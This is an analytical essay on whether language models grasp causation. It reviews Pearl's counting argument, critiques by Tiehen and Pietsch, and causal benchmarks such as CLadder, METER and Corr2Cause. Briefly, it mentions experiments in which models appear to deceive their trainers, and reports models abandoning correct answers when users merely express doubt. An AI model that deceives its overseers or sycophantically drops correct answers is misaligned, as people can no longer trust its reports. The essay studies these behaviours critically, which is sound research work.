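An old objection to tests like Pearl's is that a machine could cheat by storing the answers. In the philosopher John Searle's famous 1980 version, the Chinese room, someone who understands no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by looking them up in a rule book. Pearl replies that the book would be impossibly long.

Ten variables that can each be 0 or 1 allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 interventions, because each variable can be set to 0, set to 1 or left alone. This count includes the intervention that leaves them all alone. A table of the probability of every outcome under every intervention has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, because each variable is set to 0, set to 1, left alone and turns out 0, or left alone and turns out 1. Pearl and Mackenzie estimate about 30 million queries for ten variables, including those that mix seeing and doing.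 In his Turing Award lecture, *The Mechanization of Causal Inference* (2012), Pearl adds counterfactuals and arrives at a table of a billion entries.

A causal graph is far smaller. If no variable has more than two direct causes and there are no hidden confounders, each variable needs at most four probabilities, one for each combination of its causes' values. Forty numbers then determine all 1,048,576 entries. Pearl concludes in the lecture that a machine can answer so many questions only by using the constraints of the domain, and that doing so is what we mean by understanding. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) reaches a similar view from the theory of compression. It defines understanding as having a compressed mental model that predicts well, and its signs of understanding include correctly predicting new data and solving hard, unfamiliar problems.

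The counting argument is strong against a complete table. A network with billions of parameters may be able to store a million entries, but the number quadruples with every added variable and passes a trillion at 20 variables. However, a test with a few hundred questions of a few familiar types requires a system to handle only those types. A system without a table also need not have a causal model, since a shortcut such as "always answer that the outcome would have been the same" is even more compact than a causal graph. So the argument makes recall an unlikely explanation of success on questions drawn at random from a large space, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts or local rules.

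Tiehen, in *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, expects language models to pass the test eventually and considers this a flaw in the test. We can't observe causal relations directly, but we can observe the words people use to describe them. A system confined to association could learn which continuations are more probable in texts that use counterfactual language about firing squads. It could then produce the right continuation without understanding what it means to intervene. It would depend entirely on people who can act and imagine, and who have written down the results.

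Pattern matching is a good explanation of success on the original firing-squad question, which has been in print for years, but it becomes less convincing as the stories vary more. If a tester invents a new arrangement of captains and soldiers each time, the right next word depends on the arrangement, and the number of associations a system would need grows in the way Pearl describes. To keep choosing the right word, a predictor would have to track, in some form, who obeys whom. It would still depend on human writers, as do people who learn from books.

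### The argument that language models cannot learn causal relations

Tiehen's *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) makes a broader argument. It starts with a study of church records from Murcia, Spain, between 1600 and 1836, in which three economists found that rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had held prayers for rain in the previous month. Prayer might cause rain, or drought might cause both, since people pray when it has been dry for a long time and in some regions a long dry spell makes rain more likely. The correlation is consistent with both explanations. Tiehen, following Pearl, argues that any learner needs some causal assumptions that it did not get from its data, and that language models start with none, so they cannot learn or understand causal relations. Most of the paper assumes Pearl's view and draws out its consequences.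 One is that language models have no theory of mind (the ability to explain behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires), because such a theory is itself causal.

This argument has the same weakness as the one from the causal hierarchy theorem, since a language model's training data may include the economists' explanation as well as the church records. Tiehen's account of how models pass tests about beliefs and desires suggests a reply, that they learn statistical relations between the words "belief" and "desire" and not causal relations between the mental states. But this is a claim about what happens inside the network, and it doesn't follow from the fact that correlations underdetermine causes. A network trained only to predict words might still represent the situation the words describe if that improves its predictions.

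Tiehen also describes behaviour that would count against the argument. A system that understood minds should use this ability all the time, for example by lying or making threats to achieve its goals, and such behaviour would be better evidence than a high score on a psychological test. Tiehen finds little sign of it, but grants that experiments in which models appear to deceive their trainers are relevant. Skilled, purposeful deception would be hard to explain without some model of the victim's beliefs. Its absence is only weak evidence that a system lacks one, because a language model that understood people well might have no goal that deception would serve, or might have learned in training not to deceive.

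In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) defends nearly the opposite view, that language models do infer causal structure from text. He proposes that they use the old method of difference, which compares cases that are alike except in one circumstance and checks whether the outcome differs. During training, a model meets enormous numbers of similar passages that differ in a few words, and it adjusts to the words that make a difference to what comes next. Pietsch compares this to an experimenter who varies one condition at a time.

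The comparison holds only in part. An experimenter chooses which condition to vary, whereas a language model in training is limited to the variation in its texts. In texts about Murcia, passages that mention prayer will also tend to come from times of drought. If they don't mention the drought, the method of difference will wrongly identify prayer as the cause. The method works if the texts mention the drought or say outright that it is responsible. Pietsch does require the training texts to be suitable, and much of the argument depends on this condition. The method may explain how a model can pick up causal structure that is present in text, but it does not guarantee that any particular model has done so.

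### Understanding as an ability and as a structure

Some of this disagreement is about what "understanding" means. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a framework from *Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, that distinguishes ability-based accounts from model-based ones. On an ability-based account, a machine understands a domain if it performs well enough there, for example on benchmarks. A model-based account also requires an adequate internal representation of the domain, so a machine can understand something in the first sense but not the second. Pearl's mini-Turing test measures an ability, while Tiehen objects that the right structure may be missing.

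In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) choose the structural sense of the term. They point out that a program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, but it would not be helpful to say the program has a model of the game. Their definition requires the network's computation to pass through an internal state from which a simple function can read off the state of the world. The model counts as learned only if that information is harder to read off from the input. The definition deliberately leaves out the effects of actions, which a causal world model must also represent. A network could therefore satisfy the definition by representing which lamps are on without representing what a switch would do.

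*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also emphasises structure. At the highest grade of understanding it describes, a network stops relying on separate memorised facts and learns a compact circuit that connects them. The change is similar to the difference between the system that memorised two sentences from the drug trial and the one that could work out the effect of a new prescribing rule.

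Tests that change names, alter mechanisms, combine interventions or delete information measure a language model's abilities directly. They are evidence of an internal causal model only to the extent that their results would be less likely without one. Probes and other methods that examine the network's internals give more direct evidence of such a model. But finding a representation does not show that the network uses it, so researchers also need to alter the representation and check whether the answers change as they should. Even a representation that the network uses may be too inaccurate to give good answers.

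A model's proven ability may be all a user needs for routine questions, but Queloz and Beckmann explain why it may not be enough for unusual ones. In their example, a doctor asks a model about a puzzling patient. A model can score 95% on a diagnostic benchmark while relying heavily on shortcuts. The doctor could look instead at how well the model did on similar patients, but which patients count as similar depends on the causes of the disease, which the doctor is still trying to find. Only facts about how the model reaches its answers could justify trusting it on a case unlike those in its record.

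We often infer one ability from another in people, because someone who can explain a disease well can usually also predict its course. Queloz and Beckmann warn that this inference is unsafe for language models, because different mechanisms may produce the explanation and the prediction. Failures are ambiguous for the same reason, since a network that gives a wrong answer may still contain a sound procedure that other mechanisms overrode.

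## Do correct answers about real causes and effects count as evidence?

Correct answers about familiar causes and effects are weak evidence of a causal world model, because a system that only recalls what people have written would give the same answers. The best-known early results of this kind come from *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, 2023), which tested language models on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs. These are about a hundred pairs of real variables, such as altitude and temperature, for which people already know which one causes the other. Statisticians had assembled the pairs to test programs that try to find the direction from measurements alone, but Kıcıman and colleagues gave the language models only the variables' names. GPT-4 chose the right direction for 97% of the pairs, 13 percentage points more than the best earlier method.

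The comparison is uneven because the statistical programs had to work from numbers, while GPT-4 could draw on everything it had read about mountains and weather. Kıcıman and colleagues also checked whether the models had seen the collection, by showing them part of an entry and asking for the rest. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the check showed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised all or much of the collection. This doesn't prove that the models took their answers from the memorised entries, because they could also have learned from countless other texts that air gets colder with altitude. For the same reason, deleting the collection from the training data would not have fixed the test.

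### Four criteria for a causal benchmark

Yang and colleagues reviewed 39 datasets and tasks and concluded that a large share of them could be solved by recall. They propose four criteria for a better benchmark, which they call desirable but not all necessary:

- *Causal rather than correlative.* The questions concern interventions or counterfactuals.
- *Open-ended.* The model has to produce an answer instead of choosing from a list.
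- *Scalable.* Testers can add more factors while keeping the same causal structure, and watch how the score changes.
- *Non-retrievable.* The setting is fictional or uninformative, so that nobody could look the answer up.

The Tübingen questions are about causes, but they fail the other three criteria. Each has only two possible answers and a single causal link, and the answer is common knowledge. Testing one link at a time also creates an ambiguity. If A causes B and B causes C, the answer to "Does A cause C?" is yes if indirect causes count and no if only a direct arrow in the graph counts.

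Multiple choice makes shortcuts easier, since a model can pick the option whose wording is closest to the question's. As a sign that wording matters, Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which performance fell when a question used a vaguer word, such as "pets" instead of "cats" when asking what to feed them. But open-ended answers are harder to mark. Some benchmarks score a model's explanation by how many words it shares with a reference explanation, which penalises correct answers that use different words. The reference explanations can also be poor. In one dataset, a man phones to comfort his girlfriend after she sends him a crying emoticon, and the official explanation of why he phoned is that emoticons are combinations of characters that represent emotions.

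The last criterion matters most for distinguishing a causal model from recall. Recall can work even when a question never appeared in the training text. A model that has read many stories about rain can say that someone who leaves an umbrella at home on a rainy day will get wet, without reasoning about that particular case. People also use memory for such questions, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, but they could answer an equivalent question about an invented world. Researchers who want to ask about the real world have had to find other ways to make recall fail.

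### Questions from fresh news

A test can ask about events that happened after a model's training data ended. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces CausalProbe-2024, a set of questions based on BBC and Guardian articles published between January and April 2024. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the questions. Each one comes with a short context and asks for a cause or an effect. The easy and hard versions have 3,461 questions each, and the wrong options in the hard version include made-up causal claims about the same article.

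The four tested models all did worse than on older benchmarks. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest, scored 99% on COPA, a set of everyday questions from 2011, and 86% on e-CARE, a later set based on general facts. It scored 76% on the easy version of CausalProbe and 69% on the hard one. Chi and colleagues conclude that the models only retrieve causal knowledge, which they call level-1 reasoning, and can't deduce anything new, which they call level-2. (These levels are not Pearl's rungs.)

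The scores don't separate the effect of newer material from other effects well enough to support this. The easy and hard versions come from the same articles, so the seven-point difference between them must have another cause, probably the more tempting wrong options in the hard version. Three of the four models also did better on CausalNet, a recent set of questions written by ChatGPT, than on the older e-CARE, which contradicts the paper's statement that scores fall steadily as the material gets newer.

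To confirm that the material was new to the models, Chi and colleagues measured how improbable two open models found the least likely words in each benchmark. Unseen text tends to contain more improbable words, as they explain in their appendix. For Llama 3, the average improbability score for the least likely fifth of the tokens was 12.2 for COPA and 7.3 for the easy version of CausalProbe. By this measure, CausalProbe's news questions look more familiar to the model than COPA's questions. But the comparison probably means little, because COPA's one-sentence items give a model hardly any context to predict from. The publication dates are better evidence that the news questions were new to the models.

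Bad questions explain only part of the drop. Volunteers checked 260 of the hard questions, three to a question, and on 232 of them at least two of the three chose the official answer. On those 232, Claude 3 Opus scored 73% instead of 69%.

A new event can also have a familiar kind of cause. An article from 2024 may be the first to report that a particular storm closed a particular railway line, but models have already been trained on text about storms and railways. Chi and colleagues admit that similar events may be in the training data, which makes a high score weaker evidence of reasoning. A low score is ambiguous too, since a model may have misinterpreted the context or been misled by a badly written option. The test also becomes less useful over time, because its articles were new to the models of 2023 but may well be in the training data of later ones.

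### Three questions about one passage

Another way to block recall is to ask about causal links that hold only in a particular story. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 4,145 passages with three multiple-choice questions about each, one for each rung, so that differences in the passages can't explain differences in scores between the rungs. One passage describes a patient whose blocked artery went untreated for four hours while the heart muscle gradually died. The questions are what caused the lack of blood to the heart, what will happen if doctors perform the standard procedure to reopen the artery, and whether less muscle would have died if they had found the blockage at the first examination.

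To remove links that models already knew, Li and colleagues described each cause and effect to three language models without the passage. They kept a pair only if all three models said that neither event inherently causes the other. This and other checks eliminated more than 90% of the candidates. Each question has five options, so guessing would score 20%. Without worked examples in the prompt, the results included:

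| | Cause or effect in the passage | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 78.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.3% | 71.5% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were the strongest models in the test, though Google and OpenAI have since released better ones. With a few worked examples, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose to 84.7% on interventions and 77.5% on counterfactuals.

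The first column tests reading comprehension. The model has to find the sentence that says what caused the lack of blood, and the answer is a causal fact, whereas rung 1 in Pearl's sense is about associations. The figures therefore don't show a fall from rung 1 to rung 3. They show that models are better at finding a cause or effect in a text than at working out a consequence that the text leaves unstated. Size matters much more for the second task. The two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, are level in the first column and 18 points apart in the last.

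The official answers could also be less reliable on the higher rungs. Human annotators supplied the answers to the first kind of question, while Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers to the other two and people edited them. Some of these answers also depend on an assumption. For example, finding the blockage earlier would have saved heart muscle only if the doctors had then treated it. But people agreed with the official counterfactual answers 91% of the time, so such problems probably account for only a small part of the gap. The human figures come from five students who answered questions on 100 passages. GPT-5 was also one of the three models used to choose which pairs to keep, so the selection removed links that GPT-5 knew, a disadvantage the students didn't have.

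The mistakes are informative because each question has four wrong options, each of a different kind. Gemini 3 Flash's errors on counterfactuals were mostly claims with no basis in the passage (51%) or claims that contradicted it or the question (26%), whereas guessing among the wrong options would have made each kind 25% of the errors. One would expect this pattern from a system that fills in a typical outcome instead of following the mechanism in the story. Listing the relevant sentences separately in the prompt raised accuracy by only 2.5 points on interventions and 4.6 on counterfactuals, so trouble finding the right sentence seems to explain little of the gap.

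### Statistical traps

*METER* gives the model a passage describing how things work. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead gave models tables of data in which the obvious conclusion is wrong. Their benchmark, CausalPitfalls, covers 15 kinds of problem with 75 questions and 75 datasets. They generated the data from structural causal models, so they knew the true effects.

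One of the traps is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the whole population reverses within every subgroup. In the example, patients who take a drug recover more often overall, but the drug lowers the chance of recovery among both the young and the old. Age is a confounder, so the figures within each age group are the right ones to use. A solver can't tell this from the table alone. If the third column recorded something the drug changes instead of age, separating patients by it could be a mistake. The solver has to know that a drug doesn't change anyone's age, so background knowledge is a legitimate part of the reasoning here.

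The easiest version of each question names the confounder and asks about the paradox, and the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of ten models, earned 41% of the available marks when it read the raw data and 43% when it could write code to analyse them. When it read the data directly, its score fell from 61% on the easiest questions to 18% on the hardest. With code, it scored 33% on the hardest. Part of the failure therefore came from trouble working out statistics from more than 500 rows of numbers, which has little to do with causation.

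The marks also depend on how a model writes up its answer. For full marks on Simpson's paradox, it must mention the confounder, describe the subgroups and say that the overall figure misleads. A short answer with the right conclusion may lose marks, especially on the hardest questions, which don't say what to include. GPT-4o did the marking, and on 150 answers its marks differed from those of human statisticians by an average of 11% of the maximum. That difference is small for the purpose of ranking models, but large compared with total scores of between 8% and 43%.

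In their smallest experiment, Du and colleagues made one dataset in which a drink improves health and another in which it harms health, and presented each under two brand names, "HealthPlus" and "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful with both datasets. Since only the name changed within each dataset, the name must have determined the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four cases, so its answers didn't depend on the name or, apparently, on the data. Each model was right in two of the four cases, which is the average expected from guessing. Four cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and these are old models, but the design separates the effect of the data from that of prior associations more cleanly than any total score does.

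Recall can also produce wrong answers. The researchers gave models real figures on research grants in the Netherlands and asked whether the figures showed a bias in favour of men. Every model either said yes or attributed the apparent bias to Simpson's paradox. A careful analysis supports neither answer, because women were not applying disproportionately to the more competitive fields, and no field showed a statistically significant difference. The figures come from the published article *Gender contributes to personal research funding success in The Netherlands*, so the models that said yes may have been repeating its conclusion.

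### Rung collapse

In the drug example, the official took the 74% survival rate among treated patients as a forecast for treating everyone, which answered a rung-2 question with a rung-1 quantity. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) use the term *rung collapse* for answering a question on a higher rung with reasoning from a lower one. They tested for it with CausalT5K, a collection of short stories about interventions, written so that the answer the correlation suggests is wrong. On 1,360 of these stories, they report collapse rates of 17.3% for GPT-3.5, 12.5% for GPT-4 Turbo, 3.7% for GPT-5.2 and 0.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

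Collapse is defined by how a model reasons, but the reported rates seem to reflect only whether its answers were right. For each of the six models, the collapse rate and the accuracy add up to 100%, to within 0.6 points. A model that misread a story would therefore count as having collapsed, and one that rejected every causal claim out of habit might appear never to collapse. The low rates for newer models do show that they no longer answer such questions with the simplest shortcut, treating every correlation as an effect, but they don't show what method the models use instead.

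### Causal ability or willingness to commit?

Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, used 454 stories from the same collection to measure separately how often models accept unjustified causal claims and how often they reject justified ones. Some stories contain a justified claim, some contain an unjustified one, and some leave the matter open. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. On the stories about observed correlations, Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 96% of the unjustified claims but accepted only 40% of the justified ones. GPT-4 Turbo made no errors of either kind.

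Haiku's score depends on both how well it can tell good claims from bad ones and how cautious it is about saying yes. It accepted 40% of good claims and 4% of bad ones, so it could tell them apart to some extent, but it was very cautious. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate these two factors, gives a rough idea of how much the caution matters. Assuming that the strength of the evidence, as the model perceives it, follows a bell curve of the same width for good and bad claims, Haiku would have judged about 77% of each kind correctly if it had not leaned toward yes or no. Its actual average was 68%. The calculation rests on only 50 claims of each kind, but it shows how a change in caution can look like a change in causal ability.

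Chang also tested whether models keep to their answers about interventions. When a user argued for a false claim, most models hardly changed their judgements. They changed them much more often when the user expressed doubt and told them to think again, whether or not the first answer was right:

| | Correct at first | Correct answers dropped | Wrong answers changed | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
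| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 13% | 65% | 85% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98% | 38% | 33% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97% | 75% | 100% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 82% | 76% | 5% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62% | 21% | 100% | 87% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was nearly perfect at first and mostly wrong after a challenge that contained no new information. It can hardly have lost its understanding of the stories between one message and the next, so the second column mainly measures how readily a model changes its answer when challenged. The result still counts against the simple view that a language model consults a causal model and reports what it finds, since consulting it again should produce the same answer.

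Comparing the second and third columns is more informative about ability. GPT-5.2 changed wrong answers about five times as often as right ones, as expected if it rechecked its reasoning. But GPT-3.5, the weakest model at the start, shows a similar contrast. A challenge may make a model more likely to call claims flawed. If most of its mistakes came from accepting flawed claims, this would correct them without any reasoning about the stories. Ruling this out would require separate figures for justified and unjustified claims.

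Refusals are even harder to interpret. On the counterfactual stories, GPT-5.2 rejected only 20% of the bad claims, compared with 75% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. Chang attributes this mainly to hesitation, because GPT-5.2 answered "conditional", meaning the story leaves the matter open, 92% of the time. A table in the same paper gives a different explanation, that the model accepted bad claims by inventing mechanisms. Hesitation fits the results better, since a model that answers "conditional" 92% of the time can rarely accept a claim.

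"Conditional" is also not obviously a mistake. A short story rarely specifies the background factors that a counterfactual depends on, so someone who applied the theory strictly would often give this answer. The annotators agreed on which stories were open, but Chang acknowledges that causal ambiguity in ordinary language is subjective and that scores on such cases measure agreement with the guidelines. GPT-5.2 may have been unable to tell open cases from settled ones, or it may have applied a stricter standard than the annotators.

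One way to distinguish these possibilities is to help a model commit to an answer without telling it which answer is right. Chang had a second model check whether each final verdict followed from the reasoning given for it, and send the answer back if it didn't. GPT-5.2 then said "conditional" less often and judged more claims correctly, whereas GPT-3.5 did not reach consistent answers even after several attempts. This suggests GPT-5.2 had some ability that its first answers did not show. But Chang also told the model to be highly sceptical and to ignore the user's hints, and did not test the parts of the procedure separately.

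Chang and Geng tried a similar remedy on rung collapse. When asked only "Are you sure?", GPT-4 Turbo corrected 31% of its mistakes and GPT-5.2 corrected 25%. With a critique that pointed out confounders and similar problems, they corrected 91% and 78%. But that critique drew on the benchmark's own explanations and stated that the model's answer was wrong. In a larger comparison, the researchers added a critique of the same length and style that contained no causal vocabulary. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 59% of its mistakes with the causal critique and 53% with the non-causal one. GPT-5.2 corrected 70% and 75%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from receiving a detailed critique of any kind. The models could often reach the right answer on a second attempt, but the experiment gives little reason to think they had been missing causal concepts in particular.

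### Do models know the real frequencies?

All the tests so far ask about causes. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) instead tests rung 1, whether models know how common things are in the real population. Its 169 tasks draw on ten large American datasets on subjects such as health, work, education and crime. One task is to give the share of 16-year-olds who have ever used marijuana. Recall doesn't invalidate this test, because it is meant to measure knowledge of the population.

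The researchers obtained a model's estimate in two ways. In the first, they asked "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" and treated the model's probability of answering "yes" as its estimate of the share. This is questionable, since a model that knows the share to be 20% may reasonably answer "no" every time. In the second, they asked for the probability directly, with options five percentage points wide. Each task then received the score

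Score = 100 × (1 − D / D₀),

with negative scores counted as zero. D is the average distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones, and D₀ is the same distance for an uninformed rule, such as always answering 50%. For yes-or-no questions about groups defined by several traits, the researchers also tried a rule that always gives 0% or always 100%, whichever is closer to the overall rate, and used the better of the two rules.

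On the simpler tasks, the best open models averaged 22 points with the first method and 41 with the second. On tasks that combined several traits, they averaged 17 and 33. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models on a selection of the harder tasks. But a rule that gives every group the overall average would have scored 46, and Plečko and colleagues note that every model would score close to zero if measured from that baseline. Web search didn't help GPT-4.1 on 11 tasks where it had scored zero.

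The scoring penalizes small errors heavily when an outcome is rare. If 4% of a group have a condition, the rule that always predicts 0% is off by four percentage points. A model that estimates 6% scores 50, and one that estimates 8% scores zero, although both estimates correctly indicate that the condition is uncommon. The results are good evidence that these models lacked precise statistics about subgroups, but a score near zero doesn't mean that a model had no relevant information.

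Plečko and colleagues connect this to the higher rungs with a companion to the causal hierarchy theorem. The theorem shows that rung-1 probabilities don't settle higher-rung questions without causal assumptions, such as a causal graph, and the companion shows that the probabilities are needed too. So if a model's rung-1 distribution is wrong, its conclusions about interventions and counterfactuals aren't guaranteed to be right.

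In the drug example, suppose an analyst has the correct graph and the correct survival rates within each group, but believes half the population has the symptom when the true share is 23.75%. The adjustment formula then gives 51% survival with the drug and 50% without it, instead of the correct 25% and 40%. The analyst would conclude that a drug that lowers survival by 15 points makes almost no difference.

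In their abstract, Plečko and colleagues go further than their proof and claim that the models' knowledge of interventions and counterfactuals must also be limited. But a model without the guarantee can still be right. For example, a model trained on the report of a drug trial can give the result even if it can't estimate how common the symptom is. Plečko and colleagues also point out that they did not test for causal knowledge. Their results are a good reason to distrust a language model's estimate, from memory, of the size of an effect in a real population. They have less bearing on whether the model understands a mechanism, since someone who knows that a sensor makes lamp Y copy lamp X can predict what the switch will do without knowing how often the coin lands heads.

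## Do puzzles with computed answers test causal inference?

Puzzles with computed answers test whether a model can work out an effect from a causal graph and probabilities stated in the question, which is one part of causal inference. Researchers invent a small world, describe it in words and have a program calculate the answer. Knowledge of the real world is little help with these puzzles, and researchers can make as many new ones as they like. But the program that writes the questions can leave patterns in them that give the answers away, so a high total score is weak evidence of causal reasoning. Scores on particular types of question are more informative.

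### How CLadder makes a question

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *CLADDER*, introduced a question generator, usually written CLadder, and used it to produce more than 10,000 yes-or-no questions on all three rungs. It works in five steps:

1. *Graph.* The program picks a causal graph with three or four variables, each either true or false. The graphs come from the causal inference literature.
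2. *Question type.* A rung-1 question may ask how common an outcome is overall. A rung-2 question may ask for the average treatment effect, the difference between treating everyone and treating no one. A rung-3 question may ask how the treatment changed things for the people who actually had it.
3. *Numbers.* The program gives each variable a probability for every combination of its direct causes.
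4. *Answer.* Using the rules of causal inference, the program turns the question into a formula that contains only available probabilities, and calculates the result. The formula also determines which probabilities the question has to state.
5. *Words.* The program picks a story that supplies names for the variables, and puts the graph, the numbers and the question into sentences with fixed templates.

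Many of the stories come from well-known books and papers, so models have probably read them. Jin and colleagues therefore added two kinds of altered story. The anti-commonsense stories replace a variable with an irrelevant one, so that smoking affects ear shape. The nonsense stories use invented words, so that "zory" affects "qixy". A model that repeats familiar causal facts should do worse on the altered stories than on the originals, while one that applies the rules should do equally well on all three kinds.

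### One question worked by hand

In the example that Jin and colleagues work through, half the population is vulnerable to a disease. Vulnerability affects both whether people get vaccinated and whether they die, and vaccination also affects whether they die. The question states these death rates:

| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable people | 4% | 7% |
| Strong people | 1% | 5.8% |

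In the puzzle, the overall death rate is 5% among vaccinated people and 4.5% among unvaccinated people, and the question is whether getting vaccinated increases the likelihood of death.

Vulnerability is a confounder, so the solver should adjust for it, as with the symptom in the drug example. If everyone got vaccinated, 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 1% = 2.5% would die. If no one did, 0.5 × 7% + 0.5 × 5.8% = 6.4% would die. Vaccination lowers the death rate by 3.9 percentage points, so the answer is no.

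The overall rates are a trap, since a solver who compares them will answer yes. They are also impossible, because the overall rate must lie between 1% and 4% for vaccinated people and between 5.8% and 7% for unvaccinated people. This error doesn't change the official answer, because the formula doesn't use the overall rates.

The question only asks for a yes or a no, and there are easier ways to get that right. Vaccination lowers the death rate in both groups, so the answer would be no whatever share of people were vulnerable. A solver could ignore the 50%, or even look at only one group. The one-word answer doesn't show whether the solver noticed that both groups agree, which would make the reasoning sound, or just got lucky.

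### From 62% to 95%

In 2023, GPT-4 answered 62% of the CLadder questions correctly, where guessing would score about 50%. A prompt that led it through the steps, from writing down the graph to doing the arithmetic, raised the score to 70%.

Newer models do much better, especially those that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Shrestha, Malberg and Groh (2025), in *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets*, tested 13 models on 1,000 questions with commonsense stories. Eleven of them beat GPT-4's original score on that kind of question, and DeepSeek R1 reached 89%. Vamosi (2026), in *CRAwDAD*, ran two smaller open reasoning models on all 10,112 questions. Qwen3-32B scored 84% overall and 72% on the counterfactual questions, while a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 78% and 68%. When the two models criticised each other's answers, their overall scores rose to 89%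 and 87%. In tests by Clarke and colleagues with reasoning switched on, GPT-5.2 scored 92% and GPT-5.5 scored 95%.

These figures come from different samples and prompts, so the size of the rise is uncertain. Without any special prompt, a 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 71% on the questions that Clarke and colleagues used. That is nine points above GPT-4's original result, or about a quarter of the gap between that result and GPT-5.5's.

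Recall of real-world facts can't explain the recent scores, because GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94% on the nonsense stories and 95% on the anti-commonsense ones. Models are also unlikely to be recalling the questions themselves. Shrestha and colleagues looked for signs that their models had memorised CLadder items and found none, and Clarke and colleagues generated fresh questions, on which GPT-5.5 did as well as on the published ones. But a model that has never seen a particular question may still have learned patterns common to questions from the same generator. Renaming the variables doesn't prevent this, because the templates stay the same.

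### Causal conclusions from correlations

CLadder states the causal graph in the question. In a companion test called Corr2Cause, the model must infer what it can about the graph from correlations. Suppose there are three variables, A, B and C, and no hidden causes. A and B are each correlated with C but independent of each other. If C caused both A and B, or if one influenced the other through C, then A and B would normally be correlated too. The only remaining possibility is that A and B each cause C, so "A causes C" follows.

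Suppose A and B are correlated, but become independent once we know C. Three graphs fit these facts: A may cause B by way of C, B may cause A by way of C, or C may cause both. "A causes C" doesn't follow, because it is false in two of the three. Corr2Cause does this check by computer, listing all the graphs that fit the stated correlations and accepting a causal claim only if it holds in every one.

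*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, which was first released in 2023 and shares many authors with CLadder, tested 17 language models on this task and found that they did little better than random guessing. Most of the claims are invalid, so a model could achieve high accuracy by rejecting everything. The paper therefore uses the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted claims that are valid with the share of valid claims that the model accepts. GPT-4 scored 29 out of 100, compared with 20 for random guessing.

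RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, scored 95 after extra training on Corr2Cause examples. Its score dropped to 55 when the researchers paraphrased the test questions, and to 68 when they changed only the letters naming the variables. Neither change affects which conclusions follow, so RoBERTa had learned something that depended on the wording.

Reasoning models have improved on the early Corr2Cause results, but by less than on CLadder. Sun, Nogueira and Silva reported in 2025 that Qwen3-32B scored 33 when asked directly and 48 when prompted to build a structured graph of the stated correlations first. In the same year, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar found that OpenAI's and DeepSeek's reasoning models did considerably better than earlier models, and that splitting the task into stages nearly tripled the scores of conventional methods. Qwen3-32B also scored 84% on CLadder, so using a graph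 seems much easier for it than deriving one. However, Corr2Cause also takes more steps, so part of the difference may come from mistakes in following a long deduction.

### A classifier that scores 87%

In October 2026 Clarke and colleagues published an audit of CLadder, which researchers had by then used in more than 20 other evaluations of language models. They generated 9,866 new questions and used them to train a random forest, a simple classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees. It received only surface features of each question, such as its length, the number of probabilities in it, whether the first probability was larger than the second, and whether it contained words like "increase" or "not". It was right 87% of the time on questions held out from training.

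The generator's code explains much of this success. Many questions about an average treatment effect state the outcome's probability without the treatment and then with it. Comparing these two numbers and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease" nearly always gives the answer, even when the question lists as many as seven probabilities.

Questions about collider bias also follow a pattern. A collider is a common effect of two variables. In one CLadder story, talent and effort both help students get into elite institutions. Among admitted students, the two are negatively correlated (−0.66), since those with less talent generally needed more effort to get in. The question is whether talent affects effort in this group. The official answer to every question of this type is no, or yes if the question is whether one cause does *not* affect the other, because the graph never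 has an arrow between the two causes. The forest scored 100% on these questions.

Language models can learn such patterns too. Clarke and colleagues tested four open models that had probably not been trained on CLadder, and they scored between 52% and 64% on it. After training on 2,000 published examples, all four scored above 80%, and after 16,000 they all scored above 94%. The models ranged from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters but improved at about the same rate, which would be surprising if they were learning to reason but less so if they were picking up simple patterns.

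Commercial models could also have learned from CLadder, since many public websites host copies of it. Clarke and colleagues mention that the team behind CausalARC, another causal benchmark, saw o4-mini produce CLadder-style text without being asked to. They conclude that models most likely score high because they learned superficial patterns from CLadder data.

### Deleting what the answer depends on

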